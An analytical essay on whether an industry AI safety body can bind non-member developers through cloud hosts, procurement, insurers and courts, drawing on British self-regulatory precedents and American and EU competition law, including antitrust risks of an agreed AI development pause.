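A private body writes a standard, and suppliers copy it into their terms of business. When the body finds an outsider in breach, it tells the suppliers, and they stop serving the outsider. If every supplier uses the same terms, the outsider may lose its whole business.

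The cloud host is the critical supplier for most AI developers, and hosts already enforce their own conduct rules. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Hosts can enforce their terms against start-ups as well as government customers.

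No large cloud host seems to require an AI safety body's certificate yet, but *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress forbid cloud hosts and resellers to offer a closed foreign model until an industry body has certified it. That plan relies on a statute, but a host could impose the same condition on anyone by changing its terms. Google, one of SAFA's organisers, also runs one of the largest cloud businesses, so it could help write the sixty-day rule and then stop hosting a rival that broke it.

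The rival could use the host's complaints process, or sue if the host had broken their contract, though such contracts usually give the host wide discretion. Competition law governs whether competitors may agree to refuse service.

### A buyer asks for a certificate

A large customer can put a standard into its tender documents and reject bidders that don't meet it. Its contractors may then have to demand the same of their own suppliers, so the standard can reach companies that never deal with the customer.

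The US government already sets conditions on the AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and in December the White House budget office told agencies to write them into contracts. The government wrote those principles itself, but Thomas proposes giving an industry body's standards the same force. Once CAISI had approved the standards, the president could make federal purchases conditional on them without waiting for Congress. The "procurement gate" in OpenAI's blueprint is a similar idea.

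A developer that refuses to get a certificate a buyer requires loses its sales to that buyer. The loss might matter little to a maker of photo filters but put a defence contractor out of business. In the United States, the developer can challenge an unduly restrictive federal tender before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, but a bank that requires the same certificate doesn't have to justify it.

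### An insurer prices or refuses the risk

Few insurers can judge a frontier model, so they have good reason to borrow someone else's standard. They can ask on the application form whether a company follows it, then charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. In July 2025 a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched with its own standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance tied to the result. Other insurers have prepared to stop covering AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026.

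An uninsured developer has to bear its own losses. It may also lose customers, because large companies often require their suppliers to carry insurance. Google could cover most claims from its own cash, but a start-up couldn't, so the need for insurance puts much more pressure on small outsiders than on large ones. State regulators in the US review the wording and prices of many policies, but they rarely decide whether a particular applicant deserved cover.

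Insurers have one advantage over SAFA's founders as judges of a standard, which is that they lose money on claims if it is too lax and lose customers if it is needlessly strict. But policies limit how much an insurer pays, so it has little financial reason to care about harm beyond that limit. It might therefore price the risk of a data leak quite well but the risk of a catastrophe badly.

### A court hears the standard as evidence

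The leading American case on industry standards is about tugboats. In March 1928, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, but neither tug had a working receiver. Four other tows received the forecasts in time and took shelter. The tugs' owner could point out that most of the industry didn't supply radios, and that only one line of tugs generally did.

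In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable anyway. An industry's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but courts make the final decision because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

So a developer that followed all of SAFA's rules could still lose a lawsuit. For Hand, it was enough that some owners had thought radios necessary and that radios were cheap and reliable, even if they weren't customary. Three companies that test for sixty days could therefore raise the standard of care for outsiders in an industry that mostly tests for thirty, if they persuade a court that the extra month is worth its cost.

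Legislatures can make this route more direct. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence in some cases if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially follows a federal framework for managing AI risk or another recognised framework. A private body would want its own standard to qualify.

The outsider has a harder case to defend and may have to pay damages. But it gets a better hearing than on the other routes, because a judge or jury with no stake in the industry hears both sides, and the outsider can bring an expert to testify that thirty days is plenty. It gets that hearing only if somebody sues, though, and most developers would rather comply than find out how a court would rule.

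### Advertisers who never joined

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in Britain has relied on gatekeepers for more than sixty years. The advertising industry wrote a code in 1961 and set up the ASA the next year to apply it. Lord Smith, then the ASA's chairman, told a public inquiry into the press, "It is not a membership system" (Smith, 2011, *Witness statement*). Advertisers fund the ASA through a levy of 0.1 percent on what they spend. They may refuse to pay the levy, but they must still follow the code. The ASA doesn't know who pays, so it can't go easy on its funders.

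Suppose a shop claims that its magnets cure arthritis and somebody complains. The council of the Advertising Standards Authority, two-thirds of whose members come from outside the industry, rules that the advertisement is misleading and tells the shop to withdraw it. If the shop ignores the ruling, the case goes to a compliance team at the Committee of Advertising Practice, the industry body that writes the code. Under the committee's *CAP Compliance* procedures of January 2025, the shop may get only 24 hours to comply, because it could already argue its case during the investigation.

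After that, the businesses that carry advertising act against the shop. The committee's members are trade associations for advertisers, agencies and media owners, and media owners' terms for accepting advertisements almost always refer to the code. Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok have volunteered to remove an advertisement promptly when the team notifies them of a clear breach. According to the Advertising Standards Authority, search engines can also drop the shop's paid links, the Royal Mail can withdraw its bulk discount, and poster companies can insist on vetting its posters in advance for up to two years if the shop breaches standards of taste and decency.

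Sometimes a public enforcer backs up the gatekeepers. Since 1988 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has been able to refer persistently misleading advertisers to a public authority, first the Office of Fair Trading and now Trading Standards, the local authorities' consumer protection service. Trading Standards decides independently whether to act, according to the ASA's *Trading Standards referrals*. Television and radio broadcasters must obey the ASA as a condition of their licences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine them or revoke their licences.

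The ASA seldom refers cases to these enforcers. Smith counted 30 referrals to the Office of Fair Trading between 2000 and 2011, while in 2010 alone the ASA got 2,226 campaigns changed or withdrawn. Advertisers may have complied because they knew the public backstop was there, so the small number of referrals doesn't show that it hardly matters. The rules on offence and social responsibility outside broadcasting are a better test of whether private rules work without a law, since Smith said they had no legal backstop. He thought the system worked there too, but as the ASA's chairman he was not neutral.

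The system is weakest where there is no gatekeeper. If the magnet shop makes its claim on its own website, there is no publisher to refuse it. The ASA can name the shop publicly and buy search advertisements to warn the shop's customers. Solicitors Journal's *Regulator in the firing line* objects that such enforcement relies heavily on cooperation and fear of bad publicity, which won't worry every advertiser.

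A dissatisfied advertiser can ask an independent reviewer to look at a ruling. The reviewer can send it back to the council with a recommendation, but the council makes the final decision, and the advertiser normally has to comply during the review. The advertiser can also go to court, for reasons that come from the Takeover Panel's history.

The ASA's claim to fairness is stronger because advertisers, agencies and publishers want different things from the code. A newspaper that refuses an advertisement gives up revenue and doesn't usually compete with the advertiser, whereas SAFA's three organisers are in the same business as the companies they might exclude.

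### The newspaper group that left

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) ruled on complaints against British newspapers from 1991. It also depended on a voluntary levy, but newspapers, unlike advertisers, had to pay to stay in the system. Northern & Shell, which owned the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine, stopped paying twice. From January 2008 to February 2009 it withheld nearly £200,000, and the PCC kept ruling against its papers throughout. When it stopped paying again, the industry's funding body excluded it.

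Excluding the publisher for leaving did it little harm and mainly punished readers. According to the announcement of January 11, 2011, which Raeburn (2011), in *Northern & Shell*, circulated to the funding body's board, the PCC would no longer formally consider new complaints about the group's titles. It would still help readers word a complaint and tell them which department at the newspaper to send it to.

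The *Express* kept its printers, newsagents and advertisers because none of them made PCC membership a condition of doing business. It also kept some standards, although it alone now decided whether to correct an error. Later that month it corrected a false claim about the number of people on incapacity benefit after a complaint from a fact-checking charity, according to Full Fact's *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011).

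Six months later, the public learned that journalists at another newspaper, the *News of the World*, had hacked a murdered teenager's phone. The government asked a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to investigate the press. Northern & Shell's owner, Richard Desmond, told the inquiry that he had left the PCC partly because he doubted its independence. Leveson suspected this explanation was somewhat self-serving but found the doubt easy to understand. Serving editors sat on the commission and on the committee that wrote its code, and the funding body influenced appointments. In his November 2012 report, Leveson concluded that the PCC lacked independence and that Northern & Shell's departure had shown it couldn't cover even the major national newspaper groups.

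Leveson wanted the press to create its own regulator, with a public body to check that it met certain standards. To make publishers join, he proposed that courts could penalize those that refused. The regulator would offer cheap arbitration, and a publisher that stayed out would deprive claimants of it. A court could therefore make that publisher bear its own legal costs even when it won, according to his report as quoted in *Leveson recommends legislation to underpin independent self-regulatory system*. A court could also weigh the refusal when considering exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of only compensating the claimant.

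Section 40 of the UK's Crime and Courts Act 2013 would normally have made publishers outside a recognised regulator pay both sides' costs in libel and privacy cases, win or lose. Solicitors Journal's *Protecting public interest journalism* notes that members of a recognised regulator could avoid paying the costs of a claimant who had unreasonably sued instead of using the arbitration scheme. Section 40 never took effect because no minister brought it into force.

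Most national newspapers, including Northern & Shell's, joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in 2014 and refused to seek recognition. A second regulator, Impress, won recognition in 2016 but attracted mostly small and local publishers. Much of its early money came from a charity of Max Mosley's family. Mosley had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*, so the tabloids were never likely to join. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither regulator and handled complaints themselves. The recognised regulator therefore had few of the publishers that had caused the inquiry.

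The press industry fought section 40 for a decade. Its trade body, the News Media Association, argued in its *Media Bill* (2024) briefing that ministers had good reason never to use it. Guy Black, who had chaired the funding body when it excluded Northern & Shell, told the House of Lords that the section held "a gun to the head" of the press. Parliament repealed section 40 in the *Media Act 2024* (2024), with effect from July of that year. The repeal removed only the rule on costs and left the 2013 Act's provisions on exemplary damages in place.

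Nobody ever applied the financial pressure, so this episode doesn't show whether it could have made outsiders join. It does show how hard it can be to add pressure once powerful companies are outside and have a principle to defend. The newspapers' principle was serious, because a state that decides which regulator a newspaper must join may end up influencing what it prints. An AI developer can't fully rely on that argument to resist a rule on testing for bioweapons, but the argument would have more force against rules on what a chatbot may say about politics.

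Meta is more like Northern & Shell than the magnet shop, because it owns its data centres and reaches billions of people through its own apps. A body that relied on gatekeepers would probably discipline small outsiders well and large ones badly, even though the large ones build the more dangerous models.

### The Takeover Panel before and after statute

The Takeover Panel bound large outsiders even though, for almost four decades, it had no statutory powers and no contract with the companies it governed. The Bank of England and the main institutions of the City of London, Britain's financial district, set it up in 1968 to police company takeovers. It wrote a code chiefly to ensure that bidders treated all shareholders fairly. About twelve people, mostly representatives of banks, insurers, pension funds and other financial bodies, ran it from the Stock Exchange.

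Bidders couldn't ignore the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, even though no law backed its rules. The Court of Appeal described the pressure on them in *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). The Panel could censure a bidder publicly or ask others to deny it the use of the securities markets. Under the Stock Exchange's rules, any breach the Panel found automatically counted as misconduct by any member involved, and the member couldn't reopen the finding. The exchange could expel the member or refuse to list the bidder's shares. The government expected anyone bidding for a public company to use an authorised dealer, and dealers had to respect the Panel's code, so a bidder that defied the Panel would struggle to find anyone to handle its bid.

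Some of these gatekeepers were using public powers. Listing shares was a statutory function, and the trade department had left detailed takeover rules out of its own regulations because it preferred to rely on the Panel. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, said the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support", but added that the important word was "visible".

Without a statute, the Panel had to decide its own terms of reference, as the Court of Appeal observed in *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Guinness Plc*. This gave it a great deal of freedom. SAFA would be in a similar position if it wrote the benchmarks that determine which models it evaluates.

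Parliament gave the Panel a legal basis in 2006, when Britain had to implement a European directive on takeovers. Part 28 of the Companies Act 2006 lets the Panel make binding rules, demand documents and ask a court to enforce its rulings. Court enforcement helps because exclusion from the City's services, though a severe threat to someone who makes a living from takeovers, may not deter someone who wants to buy only one company. It proved useful against Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa. He and his associates had bought more than 30 percent of the company that owned Rangers football club, and the Panel ordered him to offer to buy the rest. He refused, and in December 2017 a Scottish court ordered him to make the offer, in the first case of its kind.

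### Which private bodies will a court review?

English courts use judicial review to check whether a public body has acted lawfully, rationally and fairly. They don't normally use it on private clubs. In the Datafin case, they had to decide whether the Panel counted as a public body or a private club.

In 1986, Datafin and Norton Opax were rival bidders for a printing company. The Kuwait Investment Office, which stood to earn a larger fee if Norton Opax won, bought shares in the printer and used them to support that bid. Datafin complained that the Office and Norton Opax were secretly acting together, which would have broken the code. The Panel found no agreement between them, and Datafin asked the courts to intervene.

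The judges rejected the Panel's argument that courts could review only powers that came from legislation or from the Crown. Government had chosen to build takeover regulation around the Panel, public penalties backed the Panel's decisions, and its power didn't rest solely on the consent of the people it governed. Lord Justice Lloyd said that the City was "not a club which one can join or not at will". The judges also asked Datafin's barrister to draft an ordinary private lawsuit against the Panel, and found the result unconvincing. Without judicial review, a company that the Panel had treated unfairly might have had no remedy.

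Datafin lost anyway, because the court found nothing wrong with the Panel's decision. Donaldson added that courts should usually let the Panel's decisions stand during a bid and correct any errors afterwards, so that bidders couldn't use lawsuits to cause delay.

Six years later the Aga Khan tried to use the same argument against the Jockey Club, which ran British horse racing. His filly Aliysa had won the Oaks, a major race, in 1989. A urine test then showed traces of what the club decided was camphor, a banned substance, and its disciplinary committee disqualified her. The Court of Appeal refused to review the decision, in a judgment that Sanders and Tidmarsh reproduce for a mock appeal in *RSM Semi-Final Respondent E-Bundle*.

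Sir Thomas Bingham accepted that the Jockey Club regulated a significant national activity, that owners who wanted to race had no effective alternative to its rules, and that government would probably have to create a replacement if the club disappeared. But government hadn't made the club part of any public system of regulation, and the Aga Khan had agreed to its rules, so he could sue for breach of that agreement. In *Mullins v The Appeal Board of the Jockey Club* (2005), a horse trainer asked the Administrative Court to reconsider the case. One judge sympathised, but the court followed the precedent.

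The Aga Khan's consent looks weak by the previous section's standard, which counts consent only if it is substantially voluntary. Lord Justice Farquharson admitted that the club's terms were "take it or leave it" but thought the consent was still real because nobody has to race horses. That reasoning may be acceptable for a hobby of the very rich, but it is harder to accept for a company whose whole business depends on the rules.

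### Where a non-member of an AI body would stand

SAFA would be American, and US courts would apply different tests, but a similar body in Britain would face the English tests. The last column below assumes that the British body has the features reported so far for SAFA.

| | Takeover Panel in 1986 | Jockey Club in 1989 | A British SAFA and a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had government chosen to rely on it? | Yes | No | Not clearly: officials encouraged an industry agreement but gave it no public role |
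| Did public penalties support it? | Yes | No | None reported |
| Had the complainant agreed to its rules? | No | Yes | No |
| Could the complainant sue privately? | Apparently not | Yes, under the contract | Uncertain |

Bingham expressly left open what should happen when a non-member who has no contract with the Jockey Club challenges it. The club could "warn off" a person who had never accepted its rules, and racecourses had agreed to turn that person away. A cloud host that refused service on SAFA's advice would be acting in much the same way as those racecourses. Lord Justice Hoffmann thought that even this indirect power was private, and that the remedies for its abuse should come from contract, competition law and the old doctrine against restraint of trade.

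Those remedies can work. The Jockey Club refused Florence Nagle a trainer's licence because she was a woman. In 1966 she persuaded the Court of Appeal that she had an arguable case, even though she had no contract with the club, and the club gave way and licensed her. But a blanket ban on women was easy to attack as arbitrary, and a developer would find it much harder to show that a sixty-day testing requirement is an unreasonable restraint of trade when a thirty-day one isn't.

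English courts are more willing to review a private body's actions the more government relies on that body. A body that avoids involvement with government and works entirely through cloud hosts and insurers may therefore have just as much power over outsiders, yet answer to no public-law court. If a British government began to require audits from a SAFA-approved list, it would increase SAFA's power over non-members but also give them a much better chance of judicial review.

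Even then, a ruling could come too late to help them. Donaldson's preference for correcting mistakes afterwards suits a market in which thousands of shareholders need to know immediately whether a bid is valid. But if a developer wins a ruling eight months after a wrongful refusal, its rivals have probably released better models by then.

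## When does pressure on outsiders break competition law?

An outsider that has no contract with a private body and can't get judicial review of its decisions may still be able to sue under competition law. The main American provision, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only when two or more parties have agreed on something. Google can usually decide by itself to test every model for sixty days, or to stop hosting models that were tested for less time. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to do either, a court can examine the agreement.

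Joint rules are suspect because companies normally keep each other in check by competing. If one cloud host imposes an unreasonable condition, a developer can move to another. A joint rule removes that option, and the companies that write it often know exactly which rivals it will hurt. A successful plaintiff collects three times its losses, so even a small risk of losing a lawsuit worries corporate lawyers.

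Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or *per se*. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives price fixing and market division as examples. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement existed and caused it a loss, and the defendants can't argue that the agreement also did some good. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, usually by proving that the defendants had market power. The defendants can answer that it also improved competition, for instance by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful agreement would have done the same. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test often decides the outcome.

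### How a costly rule can profit the firms that write it

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule costs its rivals more. A fixed cost can easily have this effect. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose every developer, whatever its size, must buy a safety audit for $5 million a year. For a large developer with sales of $5 billion, the audit costs 0.1 percent of sales. A start-up with sales of $20 million and a profit of $4 million would lose $1 million a year, so it closes. If the large developer gains $12 million of the start-up's sales and keeps half of that as profit, it earns $6 million, which is $1 million more than it paid for its own audit. If ten such start-ups close and it gains as much from each, it is $55 million better off, because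 it still pays for only one audit.

Mark Thomas, who favours an industry body under federal supervision, argues in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that compliance costs "are not a meaningful moat" at the frontier, where models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. He is probably right about the price of an audit, but less clearly right about a two-month delay, which could make a new company lose its funding. His argument also doesn't cover a small developer that falls just inside the threshold. Thomas concedes elsewhere that incumbents would want to set that threshold to their own advantage.

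To decide whether a rule is illegal, American courts have looked at who made it, how the body applied it and what happened to companies that broke it. A rule isn't illegal merely because small firms find it harder to afford, which is true of most safety rules.

### Seven American cases

The Fashion Originators' Guild of America was a group of dress and textile makers that wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs. Copyright and patent law didn't protect the designs, so the guild's members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because of threats, and the guild sent its own shoppers to check on them. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order against the scheme. The Court held that even if copying was wrong, competitors had no right to band together to punish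 it. It described the guild as "in reality an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and tribunals.

Radiant Burners made a gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, twice refused it a seal of approval, and utilities then wouldn't supply gas to anyone who used the burner. Radiant said that the association's tests followed no objective standard and that its competitors had influenced them. The lower courts dismissed the claim, reasoning that the loss of one manufacturer hardly hurt the public. In 1961 the Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that a joint refusal of this kind is illegal in itself, even if the victim is small. The Court ruled before any trial, so it took Radiant's account of the tests as true.

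Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In February 1959 the exchange told its members to cut the lines, without warning Silver or explaining why. The Supreme Court held in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) that this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. The exchange's duty under federal law to police its members could excuse some restraints on outsiders, but not one imposed without notice, reasons or a hearing. The justices were more willing to let an antitrust court review such a decision because the SEC had no power to do so at the time.

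Nearly every state had adopted the boiler safety code written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1971 Hydrolevel, which made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman worked out a question to send to the society, and the chairman then drafted the society's answer, which implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. Salesmen showed the answer to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, because the volunteers had used its reputation to harm Hydrolevel and it was in the best position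 to prevent a repetition.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative of about a hundred office-supply shops, expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. An appeals court thought *Silver* made this automatically illegal. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1985, holding that expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need, and that antitrust law doesn't guarantee a hearing. The shop could still try to prove that its expulsion had harmed competition.

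The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which the antitrust laws allow. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, because a private association whose members have money at stake isn't a legislature. A standard-setting body can expect leniency if it relies on expert judgement and prevents its process from being "biased by members with economic interests in stifling product competition".

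The last case involved a state agency, North Carolina's dental board, where practising dentists held six of the eight seats. After dentists complained about cheap teeth whitening in salons and shopping centres, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop and urged shopping centres not to rent space to them. State law didn't say that whitening counted as dentistry. States are immune from the Sherman Act, and the board claimed the same immunity. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that claim because competitors controlled the board and no disinterested state official had supervised the letters. For a board like this to be immune, a supervisor with the power to veto or change its decisions must actually review their substance, not just have the opportunity to do so.

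### What a careful body would take from them

A body that wants to stay on the right side of these cases should publish objective criteria before it judges anyone, and be able to show that a failed model failed them. It should keep a company's employees away from decisions about that company's rivals. Hydrolevel's fate suggests that this has to include informal answers and advice, not just final votes. And if it claims immunity because a state gave it power, a state official with no stake in the market must actually review what it does. (Federal bodies get their protection from federal statutes, and the tests are different.)

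The law on procedure is less clear. Under the 1985 case, failing to hold a hearing doesn't break the law by itself, but a body that decides in secret will find it harder to persuade a jury that it was concerned with safety and not sales. A body with real power over outsiders can reduce this risk with little effort by giving notice and written reasons and allowing an appeal.

### The European rule for bodies that authorize their rivals

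The two main prohibitions in EU competition law are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101 covers agreements that restrict competition, including the rules of associations, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position. On December 21, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied them in two cases about sports bodies that decided whether competitors could enter their markets.

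The International Skating Union, which organises the speed skating world championships, could ban skaters for life under its rules if they raced in events it hadn't authorised. Two Dutch skaters complained to the European Commission after a Korean company tried to start a new competition. In the European Superleague case, twelve leading football clubs announced their own league in 2021, and football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, threatened to exclude the clubs and their players from other competitions. UEFA runs the Champions League, so it would have been deciding whether to allow a rival to its most profitable product.

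The court objected to the excessive discretion that both sets of rules gave the body, not to prior approval itself. A body that can authorize its own competitors has a conflict of interest, and it may use that power only under transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria, with effective review by a court. Without such limits, the rules restrict competition "by object", which is roughly the European counterpart of conduct that is illegal in itself. EU courts had sometimes excused restrictive professional rules that served a genuine public interest. The 2023 rulings removed that excuse for rules of this kind, which are now lawful only if the body proves that they bring benefits that consumers share and that less restrictive rules couldn't have achieved.

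Later rulings have mostly gone the same way. A Madrid court applied the judgment in May 2024 and found that FIFA and UEFA had abused their position, and an appeal court upheld the finding against UEFA in October 2025. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against FIFA transfer rules that could make a player's new club pay compensation to the old one. In August 2025 the Court held, in a case brought by the Belgian club RFC Seraing, that national courts must be able to check sports arbitration awards against basic principles of EU law, including competition law. A body therefore can't meet the reviewability requirement just by sending outsiders to a private arbitrator.

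An authorization rule can break EU competition law simply because it lacks proper criteria, even if no one has used the rule yet. US law is less strict on this point, since an outsider generally has to show that an exclusion was a boycott by firms with market power, or that it harmed competition.

### Shared tests, a joint refusal and an agreed pause

Shared test methods carry the least risk. Suppose SAFA publishes a test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen and lets developers choose whether to use it. An American court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the benefit is clear because customers could compare results. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, standards similarly raise little concern if anyone may take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and access is on fair terms. OpenAI and Anthropic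 evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. The danger is in the test's content. If the test failed any model without a remote off-switch, open-weight developers would have much the same complaint as the makers of plastic conduit.

A joint refusal to host uncertified models is far riskier legally. SAFA would correspond to the gas association, cloud hosts to the utilities, and an uncertified developer to Radiant Burners. If the hosts together control most of the computing power that developers can rent, an American court could well treat their agreement as illegal in itself. A host that made its own decision after reading SAFA's published results would be much safer, because there would be no agreement. Google's position would still be awkward, because a plaintiff would look for messages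 between its cloud business and the staff who work on SAFA. In Europe, a developer such as Mistral could argue that its competitors had acquired the power to authorize it, and could ask to see the criteria.

Bad gas heaters can kill people, and the gas association's motion to dismiss still failed, so it may not be enough for the hosts to argue that a frontier model might do much more harm. They would have a better chance of defending a narrow, temporary refusal of one model, based on specific evidence and open to a quick appeal, than a general rule against hosting uncertified models.

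An agreed pause, in which developers promise each other to stop training or releasing models for a time, is the hardest of the three to defend. Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an agreement to restrict output. Safety is a poor defence to that charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves because they feared that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a defendant can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

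In the earlier example of five developers, delaying one model reduced expected harm to the public by 22. Under the engineers' case, a court would probably give that reduction no weight. The developers could still argue that buyers can't judge a model's safety, so a common delay gives them a better product. In 1999 the Supreme Court showed some sympathy for a similar argument about dentists' advertising. But the argument covers only harm to customers, so it wouldn't cover harm to a hospital hacked by somebody else's AI agent.

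A pause also differs from a boycott because it hurts the members' own customers rather than developers outside the agreement. Those developers can keep releasing models while their rivals wait, and will probably gain customers. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers say the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on September 12, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three responded favourably in public. The subscribers claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

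Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This may be a weakness, since four executives can praise the same idea without promising each other anything. But the plaintiffs can quote one very useful exchange. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that there was no need to wait for one.

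### What authorities and scholars have said

American officials have encouraged cooperation in general but distrusted the AI companies' request. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some "safety zones". They later invited comments on a replacement until April 24, 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, calling the guidelines' replacement "key to promoting certainty". At a conference in April 2026, he also warned AI companies about information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

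Officials were less receptive after Amodei's essay. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". His personal opinion was that they wanted barriers to entry, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration came to share this view. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition enforcer argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, while a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

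Scholars and lawyers disagree about how much the law prevents. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by two advocates of an exemption, describes in-house lawyers who won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. It cites testimony from Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that members hadn't even discussed how to counter distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Members do share information to detect it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). By contrast, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room than the companies' request implies. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

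The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case might bar agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, which would limit what they could promise in guidance. Just Security notes that guidance also wouldn't stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, or claims under state law.

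Informal encouragement from the White House is not a defense under competition law. In 1940 oil companies defended a price-raising scheme by saying that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held that it made no difference whether officials had "winked at" the scheme or "tacitly approved" it. So the companies behind SAFA can't defend themselves by saying they were told to reach agreement within the industry, nor can the accord's signatories by saying the president attended the lunch.

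### Exemptions and the Defense Production Act

Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the ventures notify the government. Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced, with due process and an appeal. SAFA might qualify if it adopted such procedures, but the amendment protects the body, not the companies taking part.

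The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would go much further. It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit AI development if they first notified the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. In court they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

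The bill expressly denies protection to boycotts in the part about sharing information, but not in the part about agreed limits. The second part covers limits on the "release, deployment, use" of AI, without saying that the AI must be the companies' own. Read literally, it might protect a group of cloud hosts that agreed, for safety reasons, not to run an outside developer's model. The notice to the Justice Department would be secret, so the developer might learn of the agreement only when its hosts turned it away.

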